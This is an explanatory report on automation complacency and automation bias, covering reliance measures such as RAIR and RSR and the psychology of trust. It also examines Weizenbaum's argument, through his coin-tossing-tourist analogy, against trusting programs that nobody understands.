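# Automation complacency: why people trust computer decisions they do not understand, and Weizenbaum's coin-toss analogy

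## What automation complacency is and how it is measured

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual risk of error warrants, usually after it has worked well for some time. The term comes from aviation, where it described pilots and air-traffic controllers who assumed that all was well while an accident was developing. It now also covers everyday situations. For example, a shopkeeper might use a computer program that calculates the yearly tax bill from takings and expenses. In the first year the shopkeeper also hires an accountant, whose figure matches the program's to the penny. In the second year the shopkeeper only glances at the previous return for comparison. By the fifth year the shopkeeper pays whatever sum appears on the screen and could not explain which rules produced it.

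The tax program is a decision aid, since the shopkeeper still signs the return. A decision aid gives a person an alert, a recommendation or an answer and leaves the decision to that person. To the shopkeeper the program is also an opaque system, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued against trusting programs that nobody understands, compared such trust to that of a tourist who finds a hotel by tossing a coin. However, opacity and complacency can each occur without the other. People grow careless with kitchen timers, which anyone can understand, and some users of opaque systems check every output against another source. Users of an opaque system cannot check an output by going through the steps that produced it, and the other ways of checking often take more effort.

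Automation bias, a close relative of complacency, means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves against other evidence. Suppose the program puts the shopkeeper's travel costs at £2,400, but the receipts in a folder on the desk add up to £1,400. A complacent shopkeeper never opens the folder, while a biased one sees the £1,400 total and still files £2,400, assuming the program must be right. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone who already believes the program has little reason to open the folder, and a tax inspector who sees only the finished return cannot tell which happened. Researchers typically studied them separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain them.

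The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the decision aid did not flag it. For example, the shopkeeper forgets to enter the interest on a savings account, sees no warning, and files the return without it. A commission error occurs when someone follows the aid's wrong advice, as when the shopkeeper claims an invalid deduction because the program recommended it. Omission errors are harder to count because there is no advice to accept or reject, and the person has only assumed from the lack of a warning that nothing was wrong.

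### Trust and reliance

The shopkeeper relies on the program but may not trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is an action that an observer can see, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best course. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

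This makes a trust questionnaire a poor substitute for watching what people do. In an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores tended to follow the advice more (r = 0.425). But differences in trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the AI, so the questionnaires alone would have predicted individual behaviour badly. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report lower trust, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, also warn that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

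### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The usual terms for this come from Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished four in 1997. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not cover.

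Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. A fire alarm might catch every fire but also go off by mistake on one day in 100. If the building has a fire once in 1,000 days, that period will bring one true alarm and about ten false ones, so staff who stay at their desks when it rings will be right about ten times out of eleven. It would be odd to blame only the staff for this. The term abuse is useful because it covers bad decisions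 about what to automate, which Parasuraman and Riley hold can promote both misuse and disuse.

### How much reliance is too much

Calling reliance excessive assumes there is a right amount, which can be defined in several ways. In experiments with AI advice, over-reliance usually means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), to improve on the AI, a person needs to follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. This standard works well for scoring answers afterwards, but it is too strict for someone who is still deciding, because a person who always knew which advice was correct would hardly need it.

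An alternative is to look at averages. Schemmer and colleagues describe an example from earlier research on automation, in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. This person does best to accept every answer, even though one in a hundred will result in an over-reliance error. Whether anyone can do better than accepting everything depends on the kind of errors the machine makes. Random errors have no pattern to show which cases need checking, but systematic errors do. If the tax program goes wrong mainly on foreign income, the shopkeeper can learn to check those returns and accept the rest.

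Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, rather than how reliable it is on average. Suppose a tax program is right on 99% of purely domestic returns and on 80% of returns with foreign income. If most returns are domestic, a user whose trust matches the overall average will be slightly too suspicious of the domestic returns and far too trusting of those with foreign income.

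Whether skipping a check is complacent also depends on how much work the check takes. The verification cost of an output is the value of the time and effort a person needs to find out whether it is right. Roughly, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the verification cost. Suppose a wrong return costs the shopkeeper £500 and a proper check takes an evening worth £20. At a 1% risk of error, the expected loss is £5, so skipping the check is reasonable. At a 20% risk, the expected loss is £100, so skipping the check is complacent even if the return turns out to be right.

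### The two-sided measure

For experiments in which people receive advice, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure that 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use. The participant first answers a question alone, then sees the aid's advice, then answers again. Without the first answer nobody could distinguish a participant whom the advice persuaded from one who held the same view all along. The researcher then computes two ratios:

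- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person started wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person started right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. The calculation excludes cases in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when someone keeps an answer that the advice matches, there is no objective way to tell whether they relied on themselves or on the advice.

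In a hypothetical example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of a decision aid. On 40 questions, the person's first answer is wrong and the aid is right. The person switches on 30 of these, so the RAIR is 30/40 = 0.75. On another 10, the person's first answer is right and the aid is wrong. The person keeps their answer on 4 of these, so the RSR is 4/10 = 0.40. On the remaining 50, the person and the aid agree, and the person always keeps the shared answer, which is right on 45 questions and wrong on 5.

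Working alone, this person would have answered 10 + 45 = 55 questions correctly. With the aid, the total is 30 + 4 + 45 = 79. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would call the aid a success and miss that the person gave up six of the ten correct answers that the aid wrongly contradicted. The table compares this person with two others who face the same questions and receive the same advice.

| | Switches to right advice (of 40) | Holds firm against wrong advice (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end (of 100) |
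|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 30 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 79 |
| A more sceptical person | 26 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 79 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85 |

The first two people have identical accuracy, although the sceptic is twice as good at resisting bad advice. RAIR is based on 40 cases and RSR on 10, so a given change in RAIR moves the total four times as far as the same change in RSR. A better aid makes the imbalance worse, because there are fewer cases in which a person could catch its errors, so those cases count for less in the total. Yet catching those errors is a large part of the reason to keep a person in the process.

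The bottom row is a bigger problem, because the highest score goes to someone who checks nothing. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe the same problem in employers' tests, where a candidate can paste the task into an AI and submit the reply. They call the success rate of the lowest-effort strategy of this kind the task's AI floor. If the floor is *c* and a candidate succeeds with probability *P*, the task keeps only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of its information about the candidate, meaning its power to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. With a floor of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.90, that fraction is about 0.06. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It appears in 16 of the 22, though all of these studies also report at least one finer measure.

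Real participants can have a very different profile from the invented one. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among the 100 participants who received advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. They passed up about seven in ten chances to correct a mistake and abandoned more than a quarter of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted. The corrections they did make roughly offset the right answers they abandoned, so their accuracy changed little, from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. Schemmer and colleagues read the low RAIR as serious under-reliance. That is correct case by case, but they had selected the reviews so that the aid was right on exactly half of them. On a yes-or-no question, that is no better than a coin toss, so people who ignored the aid altogether would have lost nothing on average.

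The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people shown only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation. Someone looking at only one of the ratios could have concluded that examples help or that they harm, depending on the ratio.

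Researchers disagree on how to count the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. In the invented example, the person and the aid were both wrong on five questions, and a careful check might have caught some of these errors. The traditional method, which another 10 of the 22 studies use, counts all five as over-reliance. By that method, the person accepted wrong advice in 11 out of 15 cases (73%), compared with 6 out of 10 (60%) under the two-sided measure. Two further studies look at the technology's influence on the decision, and they class a rightful switch to correct advice as "beneficial over-reliance". Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

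Neither ratio measures whether participants checked the advice. Someone who studies the question hard and still accepts wrong advice gets the same score as someone who never looked, though only the second is complacent. The procedure also requires participants to form an opinion before they see the advice, which the shopkeeper with the tax program never does. Nor does it suit operators who watch an automated system for hours and have no question to answer until something breaks. For that kind of work, experimenters compare how many malfunctions people detect when automation runs the task with how many they detect when they run it by hand.

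## Weizenbaum's coin-tossing tourist and the case against programs nobody understands

The original wording of Weizenbaum's comparison with the coin-tossing tourist has not been traced. It does not appear in his 1972 article in *Science*, a 1985 interview in the MIT newspaper *The Tech* or a 1987 debate in *Der Spiegel*. He made the underlying argument repeatedly in his writing from 1966 onwards, and parts of it are stronger than the comparison makes them seem.

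### ELIZA and the credibility of computer output

Weizenbaum taught computer science at MIT, where in 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. It looked for key words in what the user typed and built much of its reply by rearranging the user's sentence. One set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Some practising psychiatrists believed DOCTOR could grow into an almost fully automatic form of therapy, and people who talked to it quickly became attached to it. *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (Oberquelle, 2003) documents the ceremony at which Hamburg University gave Weizenbaum an honorary doctorate. A speaker there quoted Weizenbaum's lesson from these reactions, that even educated people credit a technology they do not understand with hugely exaggerated powers.

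Weizenbaum at first thought that explaining a program would cure people's misplaced trust in it. *ELIZA* starts from the saying that to explain is to explain away. Once somebody sets out a program's rules in plain language, it no longer seems intelligent, and the reader sees a set of simple procedures. The ELIZA program was small enough for this to work.

In the same paper, Weizenbaum also wrote that "the whole issue of the credibility (to humans) of machine output demands investigation", since important decisions increasingly depended on it. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he had built the program for experiments on how people interpret computers, but he never pursued them. In 1966 he still assumed that some human being was "ultimately responsible" for interpreting "what the machine says", but six years later he used the same phrase to say that this person had disappeared.

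### Theories and patchworks

The later argument began as a lecture in Hamburg in November 1971. The weekly *Die Zeit* printed it in January 1972, and *Science* published an English version, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, that May. In it, Weizenbaum (1972) distinguished programs that rest on an explicit theory from programs that do not.

Weizenbaum's examples of programs with a theory were Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and Mathlab, which did algebra and calculus. A user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer has either found a programming error or disagrees with a piece of mathematics, and can look up the mathematics. For example, if Mathlab gives x² as an integral of 2x, the user can differentiate x² and see whether the result is 2x, without knowing anything about Mathlab's code.

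Many of the programs on which governments and armed forces relied had no such theory. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". He had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built these programs over many years, and most of the original members had left by the time the programs came into use. Programmers copied in methods from programs like Mathlab, which made the patchworks work better, but they still had no theory against which anyone could check a result.

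Small programs could end up in the same state. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes a programmer who writes no documentation and so becomes indispensable. He is like a bank employee who does little work but is the only person who knows the combination to the safe.

A well-designed program can also produce outputs that nobody can explain. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's views, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how Deep Blue works in general and still be unable to explain a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Understanding a program's method is therefore different from understanding an individual result, and Weizenbaum's distinction is mainly about the method.

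Weizenbaum found an early statement of the danger in a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener accepted that people might eventually come to understand any machine they could build. But he worried about how long this would take, because criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Merkur's *50 Jahre Black Box* (2017), an essay on the history of such complaints, illustrates this with a driver who reaches for the brake after the car has already hit the wall. Wiener's evidence came from draughts programs that could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training. His warning applies to any machine that works faster than people can follow, whether its program has a sound theory or is a patchwork.

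By 1972 Weizenbaum thought this situation had arrived. As a result, he argued, people were making decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knew and nobody could change. A programmer who does not know what the parts of a system do cannot predict what an alteration will break, so any substantial change is likely to stop the whole system working. Weizenbaum pointed to the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but too many people depended on. Such systems could grow, but nobody could correct them or do without them.

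Weizenbaum's most serious charge was that policy-makers had handed their decisions over to a technology they did not understand, while keeping up the illusion that they still made them. As a result, he wrote, "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". His father used to invoke the highest authority with the words "it is written", but Weizenbaum could then read what was written, imagine its author and eventually disagree, whereas a patchwork program has no author to imagine. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, whom Merkur quotes, had made a related point in 1967, when he argued that a large program has many programmers and none of them understands all of it. He was answering the common claim that a computer does only what its programmer tells it.

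Taken literally, the charge is too strong, because people ordered the targeting system, paid for it and acted on its list of targets. Later in the same article, Weizenbaum insists that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences. People remain responsible when a system is opaque, but the opacity makes it hard to find out who decided each rule, so everyone involved has an excuse.

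### Understood by whom, and for what purpose

An obvious difficulty with this argument is that hardly anybody fully understands any program. In the 1980s Weizenbaum gave the example of GLOBUS, a simulation of the world economy written in Berlin, which he thought nobody could understand. It had about 10,000 lines of code. According to Merkur, an average iPhone app in 2013 had about five times as many. Every programmer also relies on code libraries, translation software and chips that other people made, so even programmers who understand their own code depend on parts they may not understand. If this made trust unreasonable, nobody could reasonably trust a pocket calculator.

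In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, Ronni Rosenberg (1980) argues that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on how someone uses it and the criteria they judge it by. Incomprehensibility is therefore not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Weizenbaum (1967) had already taken a similar view of conversation in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, arguing that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines.

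Rosenberg then asks what a person needs to know in order to rely on a system. A person could trace the program's operations until the output makes sense, but few people have the time. She cites John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who observed that an employee cannot spare a week to do by hand what a computer does in five minutes. It is more realistic to know the theory of how the system should behave. Most users of MACSYMA, a large program for algebra and calculus, knew nothing about its software, but they knew enough mathematics to recognise an error. This still leaves open whether the theory is right and whether the program follows it. Testing can help with the second question.

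By this standard the shopkeeper's tax program is more like Mathlab than a Pentagon war game. The shopkeeper does not understand it, but tax law is public, so an accountant can check the result against the law without seeing the code. By the fifth year the shopkeeper can no longer say which rules apply. Reading the code would not fix this, but talking to the accountant for an hour might.

Rosenberg also describes how a system can be incomprehensible in relation to the problem its users believe it solves. Tests of the program are unlikely to catch this failure. Suppose a council buys a program that ranks flats by the number of complaints about damp, and its housing officers come to treat the list as a ranking of how bad the damp is. Flats whose tenants have given up complaining will be at the bottom. A test against the specification would find nothing wrong, because the program counts complaints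 correctly.

Rosenberg thought that, in practice, users of large systems had to either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and that many went from relying on the computer to trusting it without justification. Not understanding a program can also suit people who want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. She quotes Wiener, who says such people can place the responsibility on a device that they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective.

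### What a safe arrival proves

Without Weizenbaum's own text, any detailed version of the coin-toss argument is a reconstruction. A plausible one goes like this:

1. The tourist followed a coin and reached the hotel.
2. The way a coin lands has nothing to do with where the hotel is.
3. So the arrival gives the tourist no reason to follow the coin next time.
4. Someone who gets a good result from a program that nobody understands is in the same position as the tourist.
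5. So the good result gives that person no reason to trust the program next time.

The argument is right about the coin, but someone who relies on a program nobody understands is not in the tourist's position. Everyone knows that a coin has no connection with the location of hotels. A program's outputs may well be connected with the right answers, even if nobody can say how. People sent messages by homing pigeon for centuries without knowing how the birds found their way. They had good reason to, because they knew that the pigeons usually came home.

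Weizenbaum's comparison is right to the extent that one success is a poor basis for trust. Suppose the tourist comes to a series of forks in the road, each with one correct turning. The directions come either from a guide who is right 95% of the time or from a coin, which is right 50% of the time, and the tourist does not know which. After one correct turning, the evidence favours the guide by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1. A tourist who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 66% sure that the directions come from the guide.

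However, if each turning is an independent test, the evidence multiplies, and ten correct turnings in a row favour the guide by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. A mistake favours the coin by 10 to 1, since the guide makes one 5% of the time and the coin 50%. Nine correct turnings and one mistake therefore still favour the guide by about 32 to 1. A long record is evidence even if nobody knows how the directions are produced.

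The 613 to 1 figure also depends on how the tourist came by the record. If 1,024 tourists each toss a coin at ten forks, on average one of them will get every turning right, and may well recommend the coin to friends. Similarly, a firm that tries out a thousand stock-picking programs and advertises the best one can show an impressive record even if none of the programs is better than chance. Only the program's record after the firm has chosen it counts.

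A success also counts for less if a bad method could easily have produced it. The coin had an even chance at each fork, so one success meant little. In the shopkeeper's first year, the program and the accountant arrived at the same tax bill to the penny. Two unconnected methods would hardly ever do that by luck, so the match was strong evidence that the first return was right. But the shopkeeper never made a proper comparison again. The next four returns add almost nothing to the program's record, because a wrong figure would have looked just like a right one.

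A program can easily beat a coin and still be too unreliable to use. Its record over many checked uses gives a better idea of how good it is. If a program gets through *n* independent, checked uses without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* uses without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. At any higher error rate, a run without errors would occur less than one time in 20.

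The limit is about 3% after 100 uses without an error and about 0.3% after 1,000. For ten uses the rule gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. Ten correct turns therefore make it almost certain that the tourist is not following a coin, but the directions could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

In the earlier example, a proper check of the tax return cost £20 and an undetected error cost £500, so the check was worth making if the risk of error was above 4%. The shopkeeper would need about 75 clean returns, one a year for 75 years, to bring the limit down to 4% from the record alone. The program's thousands of users could together build such a record in a single year if somebody checked a sample of their returns and published the errors.

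Weizenbaum's own examples had hardly any track record to examine. A Pentagon war game might predict how a nuclear exchange would go, but nobody has ever fought one, so nobody could compare the prediction with the outcome. Showing from experience alone that a missile control system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without a failure, which nobody can collect. The calculation that justifies trusting a homing pigeon therefore can't justify trusting systems like these, and on this point Weizenbaum's examples support his case better than his analogy does.

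### Why a record may not carry over

All these figures assume that the uses are independent and that the next one will resemble the last. Weizenbaum's 1972 article describes a case where independence failed badly. On 11 September 1971 a single programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once while a satellite was monitoring their instruments. Clean records can mislead for the same reason, because a program that handles a thousand nearly identical cases correctly may only have passed the same test a thousand times.

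Suppose a tax program has completed 1,000 returns without an error, and 20 of them included foreign income. Its error rate on a similar mix of returns is probably below 0.3%. For returns with foreign income, 20 cases are only enough to show that the rate is probably below about 15%. A shopkeeper who opens a shop abroad would be wrong to rely on the lower figure, because the shop's returns will now include foreign income.

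Understanding lets people predict which changes will matter. A tourist who knows that a guide grew up in Lisbon will expect worse directions in Porto. If the tourist knows only that the directions have been right 200 times, they cannot tell whether the guide depends on knowledge of the city, street signs or daylight until one of these is missing. Users of Mathlab face less risk from such changes, because the rules of calculus stay the same.

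If, as Weizenbaum claimed, nobody can alter a patchwork program, this problem gets worse in a way he did not spell out. A program that never changes builds up a longer record and so looks increasingly trustworthy, while the conditions it was written for gradually disappear. Updating the program creates the opposite problem, because part of its record then comes from code that has been replaced.

### Trust based on reliability

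*Computer Power and Human Reason* had a mixed reception among scientists. Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who had helped to create Dendral, called it "a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a less polite review, complaining that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he believed. McCarthy thought the book used computers as an example to support the view that the scientific outlook is morally wrong.

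At its strongest, this objection is that Weizenbaum must choose between two claims. If he means that programs nobody understands give bad answers, people should test them and use the ones that do well. If he means that it is wrong to let a program decide at all, then its accuracy is irrelevant, and so is the tourist analogy, which depends on a coin toss being a bad way to find a hotel. At the ceremony in Hamburg, the computer scientist Wilfried Brauer defended Weizenbaum against the charge of hostility to science, describing him as a critic of scientific thinking and the place people give it in their lives, but not an enemy of computer science or even of AI. That is a fair reading of the 1972 article, but McCarthy's complaint still has some force, because the article doesn't separate the worry that nobody can tell whether a program's output is right from the worry that nobody can take responsibility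 for it, and the two need different answers.

The philosopher Alex London gave a strong reply to the first worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to, because careful observation showed that the drugs helped. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so verifying that a treatment works can matter more than explaining why, and he holds that the same is true of a diagnostic program.

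Weizenbaum's own article contains an example that supports London's argument. To explain how the microscope changed people's view of themselves, he describes the old theory that disease came from an imbalance of humours, which doctors treated by bleeding the patient. Anyone who knew the theory could have explained why a given patient needed to lose blood. But a patient who trusted bleeding because its theory made sense would have done better taking aspirin without any theory of how it worked.

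The comparison with medicines also shows how much testing this kind of trust requires. In a good trial, researchers fix the drug, the dose and the type of patient in advance, and compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. Doctors who give the drug to children after a trial on adults are guessing at its effects. The maker also cannot change the formula every month without notice, whereas software companies routinely make comparable changes to their programs. London's argument supports trust in opaque programs that have been tested in a similar way, and these are far fewer than the programs people trust.

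Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a general version of this position in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing the results of an opaque process if the process reliably gives correct results. For evidence of reliability, programmers can check that the code does what its designers intended, compare its results with measurements, and test whether the results change under different assumptions. Researchers can also look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and experts can judge whether the approach makes sense.

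This is better than relying on a record alone, because each source of evidence can fill gaps in the others. For example, checking how a simulation behaves under changed assumptions may give some warning about conditions its record doesn't cover. But several of these checks depend on people who understand a good deal about the system, even if nobody can follow every step, so the view doesn't support trusting a program that nobody understands at all. It also doesn't specify which process has to be reliable. In the tax example, the program was reliable over 1,000 returns but largely untested on the 20 with foreign income, and a return with foreign income belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution.

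In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma also argue that a reliable medical program can give a doctor good grounds for believing a result, but that the doctor still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient. A program might correctly predict that an operation would add six months to someone's life, but the patient might reasonably prefer to spend the remaining time at home.

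### Reasons that people can contest

None of these replies answers the second worry. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and the manager explains that the bank's program is right about 97% of applicants. This gives the applicant no reason for the refusal that they could dispute. The program may have confused them with someone of the same name, or treated a year of parental leave as unemployment. The figure implies that about three in every hundred decisions are wrong, but it can't be used to identify which ones.

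If the manager says instead that the bank refuses anyone who missed two payments in the past year, the applicant can bring in bank statements to show that only one was late. The applicant can also object to the rule itself, arguing that payments missed during a hospital stay should not count. Weizenbaum had this kind of argument in mind when he complained that patchwork programs leave people with no theory to agree or disagree with. People most need to be able to argue this way when a program's output is treated as proof against them, as it was against the British sub-postmasters who went to prison over false shortfalls reported by the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

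Not everyone needs reasons of this kind. Someone who takes aspirin for a headache bears most of the risk and can stop if it does not help. The applicant did not choose the bank's program and cannot opt out of it, and neither could a Vietnamese villager whose home appeared on a list of targets. The comparison with the tourist is weak here, because the tourist chooses the method and suffers the consequences. A coin-tossing taxi driver with a passenger would be closer to Weizenbaum's real concern, because the passenger could fairly demand a better reason to trust the coin than that it has worked so far.

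People who can explain their decisions can also lose that ability when they rely on a program. In *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, he imagines a country doctor near Boston who buys a diagnostic program because it seems wrong to deny patients the best available help. A year or two later, the doctor has lost interest in the patients and become a servant to the program. This could happen even if the program were accurate. The other guest, the computer scientist Klaus Haefner, replies that such systems might take over routine examinations and leave doctors more time to care for patients as people. Either outcome is possible, probably depending on how the practice uses the time it saves. But extra time would not solve the whole problem, because a doctor who no longer forms a diagnosis can still be kind to patients but cannot tell them why the program is right or notice when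 it is wrong.

A bank could also have a second program explain each decision. That would help the applicant only if the explanation gave the real reasons for the refusal. Experiments described later in this report have tested how explanations affect people's judgement.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics now provides a clear case where trust is warranted without understanding. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written out in full in a formal language. A program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In a system such as Lean, the kernel, which does the final checking, is small enough for experts to examine closely. A proof that passes the check is valid however it was produced, even by tossing coins.

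The story of the tourist obscures the difference between finding a hotel and checking that it is the right one. Checking is much easier, because hotels have signs. A tourist who reads the sign does not need to trust the coin, and risks only some wasted walking. When people cannot check a result directly, they need a record of past successes instead.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of every finite group, a group being roughly a system of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Few people could ever read the whole human proof, and nobody now has to read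 it to know that the theorem is true.

Someone still has to understand the question. A proof checker can confirm that a proof supports a particular formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If a definition contains a slip, the checker may correctly accept a proof of something trivial. Rosenberg's council had the same problem with its damp flats, though here the part that requires human judgement may be a few pages long, and nobody needs to read the enormous remainder.

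STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each author may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

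## Why people stop checking: the psychological explanations

The shopkeeper who hired an accountant in the first year knew that the tax program could be wrong, and nothing later ruled this out. Psychologists have several explanations for why such people stop checking anyway. Some concern attention, others concern trust and belief, and one holds that many of these people are doing nothing wrong. What would help depends on which explanation is right. Seeing the program make a mistake may be enough for someone who believes it never does, but it would do little for someone who is too busy to look.

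### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute complacency to manual and automated tasks competing for attention when a person has several things to do at once. Manual tasks have an advantage because they go wrong as soon as anyone neglects them. Pilots soon drift off course if they stop steering, but on almost any flight they can stop watching an automated fuel system and notice no difference.

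On this theory, a person may look at the right display without taking in what it shows. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how managers of industrial plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings. She remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation bias can arise in the same way. The shopkeeper may read the £1,400 total on the receipts without noticing that it contradicts the £2,400 on the screen.

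If competition for attention is the cause, people should miss more failures when they have more to do, and very few when watching is their only job. The experiments that Lee and See review fit this pattern. But Bainbridge cites older research on vigilance that found even a highly motivated person can watch a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If so, removing the other tasks would help only for a while. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the results depend on how long people watch or how often something happens.

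Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated an operator with a connectionist model, which represents the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. Neither effect requires the operator to have any opinion of the machine, which suggests that some complacency could be a by-product of ordinary learning.

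### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They concluded that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. Those with high self-confidence and low trust tend to take manual control, and those with low self-confidence tend to leave the work to the automation.

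Two people who trust a program equally may therefore treat it differently. An accountant with moderate trust in the tax program will redo the sums, while a shopkeeper who trusts it just as much but has no confidence in their own grasp of tax will accept the result. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system based on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

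Trust also takes time to catch up with changes in performance. Lee and Moray found that a fault affects trust most at first, then less and less, roughly along an exponential curve. Their equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Suppose an update makes a program much worse, and each month a user loses a fifth of their remaining trust above the level the program now deserves. About half of that excess trust will remain after three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and about a tenth after ten months (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

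That calculation assumes the user sees the faults. According to Lee and See, people may watch a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails. People who distrust a system switch it off and never see it working well. A small difference in initial trust can therefore grow until one person uses the automation for everything and another never uses it.

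Complacency is different from having a trusting personality. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how capable a system is.

### What users of an opaque system have to go on

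Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The shopkeeper might trust the tax program because its first return matched the accountant's, because it applies the published tax rules line by line, or because its makers designed it for small shops.

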